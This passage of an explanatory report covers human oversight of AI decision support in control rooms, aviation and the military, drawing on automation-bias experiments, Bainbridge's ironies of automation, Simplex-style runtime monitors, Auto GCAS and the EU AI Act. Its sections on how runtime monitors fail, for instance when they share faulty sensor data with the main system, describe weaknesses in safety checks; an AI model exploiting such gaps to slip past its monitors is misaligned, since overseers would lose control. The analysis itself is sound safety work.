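| | Partial assessments hidden | Partial assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
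| Assessments agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, but both came from the same model and could share its mistakes, much as the two vanes on Lufthansa flight 1829 froze from the same cause. Their inference is usually reasonable, since independent sources that agree are more likely to be right, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them otherwise.

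The reason disagreement changed so little is less clear. The display did not explain what a disagreement meant, and the assessment from photographs tended to be that the price was reasonable, so people may not have taken the conflict seriously. Mishra and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked at the partial assessments. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than the rest because they depend on only eight cars with agreeing assessments and eight with disagreeing ones.

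### Advice from several AIs

An operator could also consult several AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time.

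With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 percent on the income task and from about 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. The difference on the reoffending task could be due to chance. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

With three AIs, people responded very differently to unanimous and divided panels:

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: divided | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: divided |
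|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, participants usually abandoned their answer when a unanimous panel disagreed with it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Following a unanimous panel still improved accuracy on average, because these panels were right more often than the participants were. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, agreement was uninformative by design.

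When one of five AIs disagreed with the rest, the share of people who switched to the majority's answer fell from 67 to 38 percent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent on the dating task. A three-to-two split did not improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and it made people less confident on two of them. In another part of the experiment, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

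Language models often get the same questions wrong, so a panel of them can agree on a wrong answer. An operator may find that agreement harder to resist than a wrong answer from one model.

### Would trained operators do the same?

People pricing used cars in an online experiment work under very different conditions from power grid operators. The participants had no responsibility for the result, no alarms to deal with and no deadline, and they had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds. Operators know their equipment, answer for their decisions and can learn over months where a tool goes wrong.

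These differences probably reduce over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. Studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Counting studies is crude, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, but the pattern makes sense because crowdworkers are often paid by the task and have little reason to check advice carefully.

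Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 percent of the time its wrong advice led them to change a correct assessment. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

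The pathologists assessed half of the images under time pressure. On those images, they did not make this kind of mistake more often, but their mistakes were larger and they relied more on the AI. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance. A hurried operator may accept advice to save time, or may ignore it because reading it takes time.

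Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's number pulled the final estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI suggests 60 and the final answer is 50, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5, meaning that both estimates influenced the answer equally. Averaging is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good, but giving the same weight to a visibly wrong estimate is a bias.

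Lufthansa's technicians were also misled at first because the frozen vanes agreed, but they corrected the mistake after looking at the readings themselves, which a used-car buyer could hardly have done. Trained operators probably over-rely on advice less than participants in online experiments do, but for similar reasons, and they probably need time and access to the raw data to correct themselves.

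### Experiments in a simulated control room

Simulator studies come closer to an operator's job. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. Each person dealt with three faults, and in the first two a tank was losing pressure. In the third and hardest, a cooling problem set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The participant had to keep the temperature under control until a field operator could fix the cooling problem.

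The first of the four groups had the basic system, the second also had prioritised alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus AI support.

Prioritising the alarms made little difference in the first two faults, but in the alarm flood significantly fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. On-screen procedures changed little. AI support helped people react and recover faster in the two simpler scenarios, but did not significantly improve performance in the hardest one. The last two groups had 21 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

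The AI tool used a model of the plant's physics and its uncertainties to predict ten minutes ahead. When it detected a fault, it calculated the range of settings with the best expected result. A second program, trained by trial and error in simulation, then suggested an exact value, which the tool used only if it fell within that range. For the first fault, the range for the nitrogen flow was 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and the suggested value was 5.6.

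Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report on 48 participants, 25 of them with AI support. The participants probably overlap with those in the larger study, so this is not independent confirmation. The table shows how long people took on average to switch the relevant control to manual, usually the first step in dealing with the fault:

| Fault | Without AI support | With AI support |
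|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s |
| Cooling fails, with an alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the differences in the first two rows are very large. Saving two or three minutes could determine whether a remedy is still available.

Participants with AI support saved time, but they did worse on questions asked during each scenario about the current state of the plant and what would happen next. They still rated their own awareness about as highly as the other participants did. They were also less frustrated, while their overall workload was about the same. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through the ordinary procedure take longer but understand the situation better. That understanding matters most when the tool is wrong. Neither study included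 a scenario in which the tool kept giving wrong advice, so the results show how much good advice helps inexperienced operators but not whether they would catch bad advice.

### Which remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy by making people accept more advice, and there was no sign that people got better at spotting errors.

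A likely reason is that most explanations describe how the tool reached its answer, which gives the operator nothing to check. "Line A is overloaded because its current exceeds the limit" will sound convincing even if the meter is wrong. An explanation that included the meter's last repair date and the readings from neighbouring lines would give the operator a way to find the error.

Showing the tool's confidence also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, and Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the methods with no effect. But Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong after seeing how likely it was to be correct. One explanation is that a confidence figure can only help if it is well calibrated and varies from case to case. This fits the trial in which prediction sets of varying size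 helped people more than sets of a fixed size.

Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Raees and Papangelis count such "cognitive forcing" among the few methods with a positive effect, along with offering a second opinion. However, it takes more effort and time, and a pilot with a collision warning does not have that time. It is also far from sufficient. The participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task had just committed to an answer, yet they gave up 79 percent of their right answers when three AIs unanimously contradicted them.

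Since agreement made people less critical and disagreement had no effect, Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. They have not tested this. Operators who know the rule could infer agreement whenever no conflict appears, and may find that just as reassuring as seeing it displayed. Showing conflicts would also have to change operators' behaviour, which it did not do in the experiment. It might work better if the display also stated how often the tool has been wrong in similar conflicts and what the operator could check, but only if conflicts predict errors in the plant concerned.

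Training may help professional operators use advice better, but the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The difference may come from training or from how the academy selects its students. The cadets were still reluctant to take correct advice, which was a more common problem in both groups than following wrong advice.

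Training that only warns operators about automation bias could make this reluctance worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. In a simulator, instructors could mix correct and incorrect advice and show operators the results afterwards, so that operators learn when and how often the tool fails. Instructors would have to include plenty of correct advice, or operators would learn to underestimate the tool.

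### When support helps

Both meta-analyses found that people did better with AI than without it. The gain was largest when the AI was better at the task than the person (0.74 in the 2024 analysis). In those cases, people with AI still did worse than the AI alone, which is a reason to help them use the advice better, since taking it away would leave them worse off. Professionals may benefit more than these averages suggest, because crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis.

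In the simulated plant, AI support was most useful when it could identify the fault and the remedy was clear. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using it mainly when operators lack time to follow the ordinary procedures, and having them work through the procedures when there is time. This seems a sensible way to preserve their understanding of the plant and perhaps their skills. But operators who use the tool only in emergencies will have little experience of judging it, so they would need to practise with it in a simulator.

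Dividing the work between the operator and the tool may be better than having both make the same decision. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The evidence is limited, since the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In alarm prioritisation, for example, the software sorts the alarms and the operator decides what to do about them. This was the only form of support that significantly reduced errors in the simulated alarm flood.

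## Who should decide when there is no time to check?

Software can sort the alarms and leave the decisions to the operator only if the operator has time to make them. When a decision is needed within seconds, people must have decided in advance whether the software may act without approval.

### Four ways to divide authority

Requiring the operator to approve every action suits actions that are hard to undo, and cases where the operator may know something the software doesn't, such as that a crew is working on the line. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) defend this rule for restoring service after a failure in critical infrastructure, where a mistake could cause major harm. The rule's weakness is that a busy operator blocks good actions as well as bad ones.

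Under a veto rule, the machine acts unless the operator stops it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this rule for steady operation and maintenance, when there is little urgency but the software might misread a sensor. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are testing F-16s that AI can fly under this kind of human supervision.

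A machine can also act alone within fixed limits. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this for balancing a power grid within milliseconds. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, best known for her criticism of automation, also argues in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the plant.

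Finally, authority can shift with the situation. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this for a submarine technician who operates the combat system while watching for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand devices. Software would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. When the technician's workload was high, the software would handle more minor alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest. It would separately estimate the submarine's exposure to attack and show more alerts when exposure was high.

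Conklin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test. They acknowledge that the technician could get used to approving whatever the software suggests, so they would log every hidden alert and regularly make the technician review some cases. Shifting authority is also difficult because the operator must always know who is in charge.

People make decisions under all four arrangements, since even a machine that acts alone follows limits that someone set. Those who set limits in advance have time to think and consult others, while an operator deciding during the event knows more about what is happening.

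### Comparing the time available with the time needed

The operator can decide only if:

time to notice + time to understand and decide + time for the action to work ≤ time until the harm

In the line A example, the line disconnects 18 minutes after the alarm at 14:02. An operator who needs 10 minutes to understand and decide still has time to approve switching at the substation, but not the slower change in the power stations' output. A veto rule would be better for the slower change. The tool could start changing the output at 14:02 and the operator could cancel the change after checking, although this would cause some needless adjustment.

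| Situation | Time until harm | What a person can do | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden imbalance in a power grid | Milliseconds | Nothing | Machine acts alone |
| Fighter jet diving towards the ground | Seconds | Nothing if unconscious | Machine acts alone, but a conscious pilot can override it |
| Airliners about to collide | About half a minute | Follow an instruction, but not check it | Machine chooses and pilot carries it out |
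| Line A, switching | 18 minutes | Check and approve | Operator approves |
| Overload forecast for tomorrow | Hours | Compare several plans | Operator chooses |

In the airliner case, the pilot formally decides but has little choice in practice. The pilot's role is mainly to carry out the instruction and perhaps notice if it is obviously impossible.

Designers should not use average times for this comparison. If operators need 10 minutes on average, many will need longer, especially when they are busy or have not been following events. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation does not have that preparation.

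### When a veto exists only on paper

A veto is useful only if the operator has time to find a reason to object before the machine acts. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, participants with AI support took 117 seconds on average to make their first move during the alarm flood. A 30-second veto period would have ended long before that. Most participants were students, and making a first move is a different task from checking a proposal, but experienced operators would have to be about four times as fast to use such a veto.

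Even if the period is long enough to check one action, the operator may not keep up when there are many. If the tool acts every two minutes and each check takes five minutes, the operator can check at most two of every five actions. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited by Conklin and colleagues, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and cannot deal with 67 percent of them.

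The operator also needs independent information. If the screen shows only the tool's conclusion, more time will not help. The deeper problem, according to Bainbridge, is that a plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster and more accurately, than a person can. She therefore calls it "an impossible task" for the operator to check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.

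This conclusion is a little too strong for some tools. As Bainbridge accepts, an operator can still judge whether a decision is acceptable overall. A grid operator cannot repeat thousands of power-flow calculations, but can reject a plan that would energise a line where people are working. Such a veto protects against mistakes the operator can recognise, but does little against a subtle error in the calculations.

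Stopping the machine must also leave the system in a state the operator can manage. A veto halfway through a switching sequence could be more dangerous than letting the sequence finish. Operators will rarely veto if their company disciplines them for vetoes that cause harm but never for approvals that do. A low veto rate is therefore poor evidence that the tool is good, because operators may be avoiding blame or may have stopped checking.

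### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's central argument is that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which includes the hardest tasks. Meanwhile, operators lose the practice that would have prepared them for those tasks. She describes several ways this happens:

- Manual skill fades. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. After long periods of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
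- Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
- Attention fails. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working.
- Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be neither. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills that operators had gained from manual control, which later operators would not have.

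More recent cases fit her account. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not notice for more than 90 minutes that their alarm software had stopped. In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan, Porter and colleagues recount in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the automation and take over in an emergency, was distracted and intervened too late. In the simulated chemical plant, people with AI support reacted faster but knew less about the plant's state. None of this directly measures how much skill operators lose over years of automation, which would require following the same people for a long time.

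Automation can still reduce the total harm, even if it makes each remaining emergency more dangerous. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and practised operators mishandle 1 percent of them, causing one accident a year. Automation then handles 99 of the emergencies, leaving the operators with one a year. If they are now so out of practice that they mishandle 20 percent of those, there is one accident every five years. The case for automation therefore depends on both how many emergencies it handles and how often operators mishandle the rest. A plant that measures only the automation's success rate will not detect a rise in operator errors.

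Bainbridge mostly recommends practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train in a simulator if manual control is too risky. They should practise general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. They can also rehearse a few responses until these are automatic, which gives them time to think. Automated systems should fail obviously instead of deteriorating gradually. The plants with the most reliable automation may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least experience from ordinary work.

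Another solution is to reverse the roles, so that the person does the ordinary work and the machine steps in only in an emergency. This keeps the person in practice and leaves the monitoring to the machine, which isn't affected by boredom.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has a primary controller, which performs well but may make mistakes nobody can rule out, and a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The primary controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats these steps many times a second:

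1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the system just after that action.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over.
5. The primary controller gets control back once the system is safe again, or once a person has approved the return.

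Take a driverless vehicle moving at 10 metres a second towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so its stopping distance is:

v² / (2a) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. The monitor checks every tenth of a second and keeps a margin of 2 metres. The vehicle travels 1 metre between checks. At 13 metres from the wall, the primary controller proposes to continue. This would leave 12 metres, enough to stop with the full margin, so the monitor allows it. At 12 metres, the same proposal would leave only 11, so the backup controller brakes and the vehicle stops 2 metres from the wall.

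The monitor must act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car going 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

If the vehicle can stop in time at the start, and the monitor allows only actions that preserve this ability, the vehicle will always be able to stop in time, however bad the primary controller is. Engineers can therefore update the primary controller without verifying the whole system again. But this guarantee holds only if the distance reading is right, the brakes work as specified and the wall does not move. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should add to developers' confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it.

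Monitors can be too cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for self-driving cars whose only response to a missed obstacle was a full stop. In the paper's own design, the monitor first sends the violated limit back to the primary software, which proposes a new action. The backup takes over only if that action is unsafe too. Switching can also become erratic if the primary software regains control too early and immediately causes another intervention.

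Simplex needs a backup action that is always available and safe. A car can usually stop, but a power grid has no equivalent. The relay that disconnects an overloaded line acts much like a monitor for that line, but disconnecting it shifts its load to neighbouring lines and can help start a blackout. A monitor for the whole grid would need verified responses to a very large number of situations.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

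The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters is an example of Simplex in which the primary controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor saw the danger from another aircraft but could not take control, and ordered the student to recover three times, as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third order, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

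The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path, plus a safety margin, touches the ground, the system starts the recovery. It always rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It stops as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

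Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of a collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, then prevent collisions. This ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off, leaving them with no protection.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would be needless. The developers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover without scraping the ground. By then, a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up, so a veto period would make no sense. A conscious pilot can still interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

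In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but its figure for lives saved is plausible because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little other chance of survival. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies into the ground. The 12 saves cannot confirm that percentage without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install the system on its own F-16s.

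Auto GCAS works in unusually favourable conditions that few control-room decisions share. The terrain does not move, one manoeuvre works in nearly every case, and pulling up needlessly is usually harmless.

### When the monitor shares the main system's faulty data

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes how the primary and backup controllers in a Simplex system usually receive the same sensor data. If a vehicle's distance sensor reads 30 metres when the wall is 12 metres away, the primary controller proposes to continue and the monitor allows it, even if the logic of both is correct.

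A monitor with bad data can also cause an accident. The stall protection on Lufthansa flight 1829 was in effect a monitor that could overrule the pilots, and it pushed the nose down because two sensors had frozen, although the aircraft was not about to stall. Hobbs and colleagues mention a similar danger for Auto GCAS. If its navigation data were wrong about which way was up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

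Suppose the main system misses one obstacle in 1,000, and so does the monitor. If their errors are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of the main system's misses come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, both miss about one obstacle in 10,000, 100 times as many. Improving the monitor's software would hardly change this figure.

The best protection against bad sensor data is a separate sensor of a different kind. Software can also check whether data are still arriving and whether the values are reasonable. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible when the pilot is flying normally, but it leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected. Engineers therefore have to decide whether it is worse to start a recovery wrongly or to fail to start one that is needed.

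Safety standards generally forbid monitors from using the output of machine-learning software, because faults in that software could spread to the monitors. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is too strict. They map the dependencies between functions to identify cases where a monitor can safely use such output. For example, a monitor that looks for obstacles could use a neural network's lane markings if neither the lane detector nor the main obstacle detector depends on the other's results. However, their example allows both detectors to use the same sensors, so a dirty camera could mislead both. Engineers therefore have to trace the dependencies back to the sensors.

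### Whose instruction prevails?

When a controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system give opposite orders, as at Überlingen, pilots must follow the onboard system. A pilot who does something else, even for a good reason, may undo the other crew's manoeuvre.

Auto GCAS follows the opposite rule, which lets the pilot overrule it. Its manoeuvre is not coordinated with other aircraft, and a conscious pilot may see that the map or the navigation data are wrong. The Lufthansa crew would have benefited from an equally clear way to overrule the stall protection.

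Two automatic systems can also conflict, for example when one would make an aircraft descend to avoid another aircraft and the other would make it climb to avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. Engineers can build one system that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this is expensive and slow to develop. Or they can keep the systems separate and deal with the most urgent danger first. Separate systems are easier to verify, but the response to one danger may make another worse.

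### Who is responsible afterwards?

It is unfair to blame operators for a result they had no real chance to prevent, but it still happens. Researchers use the term "liability sink" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's output without having created it or been able to correct it. Giving operators a veto they can't realistically use can easily put them in this position, because the records will make it look as if they could have stopped the action and did not.

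Ryan and colleagues at the University of York propose mapping four kinds of responsibility before an accident happens. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. Causal responsibility, which software can also have, means having contributed to the result. Legal responsibility includes liability to pay compensation or face punishment. Moral responsibility, which software can never have, means in their use that others can reasonably ask for a justification, whether or not blame follows.

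The first map shows each person, organisation and AI system, with their tasks and the information they pass to each other. Analysts then add possible failures, such as "late" or "insufficient", and trace who would be responsible for the consequences. In a simple example, a car's software warns of a pedestrian and the safety driver brakes. If the warning is late and the car hits the pedestrian, the driver is accountable for a collision that the software helped cause.

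The map of the Tempe crash includes many causes besides the distracted driver. The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost her previous path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. It also had limited ability to brake by itself. Uber had not assessed the risks adequately, had underestimated how much drivers would come to trust the automation, and had not monitored their attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability. The driver was held criminally liable for endangerment.

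The driver neglected her task, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge considered humanly impossible, and the map shows the company's part in that. The map works less well inside the company, where Ryan and colleagues could not trace decisions to individuals, a common difficulty when many people contribute to a system.

The crash map relied on an investigation that had already found the failures. Ryan and colleagues also mapped a medical tool during its development, which is a better test, but there was no accident to show whether they had found the right problems. The maps would be more useful if they included how much time the operator has for each duty and how much it requires. An entry such as "operator vetoes within 30 seconds; needs two minutes" would reveal an impossible duty before anyone was held responsible for failing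 to perform it.

### Decision support in the use of force

Armed forces use decision support tools to help choose whom or what to attack. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published with its own observations, says that people must make the judgements the law requires, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders may use software to inform these judgements, but they remain responsible for them.

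The ICRC's main worry is that people will approve a tool's recommendations without scrutinizing them. In the past, different people might have identified an object, assessed the threat and planned a response, and each could have noticed a mistake. A tool can merge these steps into one recommendation, which leaves a single person to accept or reject the whole chain. Over-reliance on the tool makes this worse, and so does an enemy who deceives the sensors. The ICRC therefore wants users to have enough time to deliberate, and to be able to challenge the output and check it against another source.

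Supporters of military decision-support tools argue that they save time and can protect civilians. Holland Michel cites some estimates that the tools could cut target search and analysis from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Armed forces that understand a situation sooner can act before the enemy does. The law also requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and to assess information from all available sources, and software can examine far more information than a staff can. It might find evidence that a building is a school when the staff would have missed it.

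The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may have these benefits. The disagreement is largely about what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts an hour of analysis to five minutes, a commander could spend some of the saved time checking the result, which might make civilians safer. The commander could also use that time to attack more targets, with less thought about each. The ICRC notes that armed forces themselves recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

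A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so the argument for automatic action within fixed limits is much the same as for Auto GCAS. But a missile defence system can misidentify an airliner as a missile, and shooting down an airliner is far worse than a needless climb triggered by Auto GCAS. An attack planned over hours or days has no such deadline, so speed is a weak reason to skip the checks.

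## What do regulators and published frameworks require?

Regulators broadly agree that AI in critical systems should have sound data, known limits and a record of what it did, and that a person should be able to overrule it. But as of December 2026, most of the texts containing these provisions are either not yet in force or not binding.

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general rules such as staff training | In force |
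| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for electricity, gas, heating, water and road traffic | Adopted; apply from December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Adopted; apply from August 2, 2028 |
| European Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Not binding; draft published May 19, 2026 |
| European aviation regulator's AI specifications | Proposed in November 2025 |
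| EUROCAE and SAE standard for machine learning in aviation | Voluntary; still a draft in 2025 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap | Not binding; published in 2024 |
| British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators' joint paper | Not binding; published in September 2024 |

In the meantime, ordinary safety law applies whether or not a tool contains AI, and some of it specifically addresses bad information. The North American grid standard TOP-010, which took effect in 2018, requires grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, a warning FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003.

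### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components used in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027. The stated reason is that delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

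A system already in use on that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private grid company that installs a tool in November 2027 could run it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change, so a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to put off updates, including ones that would make the tool safer.

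The duties that already apply under the EU AI Act are modest. Companies that develop or use AI must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), most of the Act's transparency duties kept their original date of August 2026.

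Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026* lists the high-risk duties of companies that develop AI or put it into service. Its dates are out of date, but the duties remain. Three of them bear directly on imperfect data:

- Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness appropriate to the system's purpose. Developers must declare the accuracy they measured, and the system must cope as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings.
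- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Is decision support high-risk?

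These duties apply to a control-room tool only if it is a "safety component", and it is hard to tell which tools are. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

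The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies apply such definitions. They are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use them as a benchmark. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes a further condition in the draft, that the organisation using the tool must be one its government has designated as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. The developer may not know which applies, because customers don't have to disclose their designation. Customers can instead require compliance in the purchase contract.

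The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leave it unclear whether the tool for line A is high-risk, because the tool does two things that are classified differently. Under the examples, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads.

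The Commission reasons that the warning system is one precaution among several, does not act by itself and causes no outage if it gives a false warning. This reasoning covers false alarms but not alarms that fail to sound. FirstEnergy's alarm software did not act by itself either, but its failure to raise alarms did harm. A better test would be to ask what operators stop checking once they have the tool.

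The amended definition may give a different answer from the draft examples, because it includes even systems that only assist, if their failure endangers people. White & Case expect it to exclude more tools than before. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* nevertheless concludes that AI for load distribution, grid stability and switching is covered. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a cautious company would treat any tool that recommends switching in real time as high-risk.

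### Aviation

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation and railways only through those sectors' own safety laws. When the EU adopts aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take these requirements "into account". This leaves much of the detail to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

In a 2024 concept paper, EASA divided AI into levels according to how it shares work with people:

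| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action |
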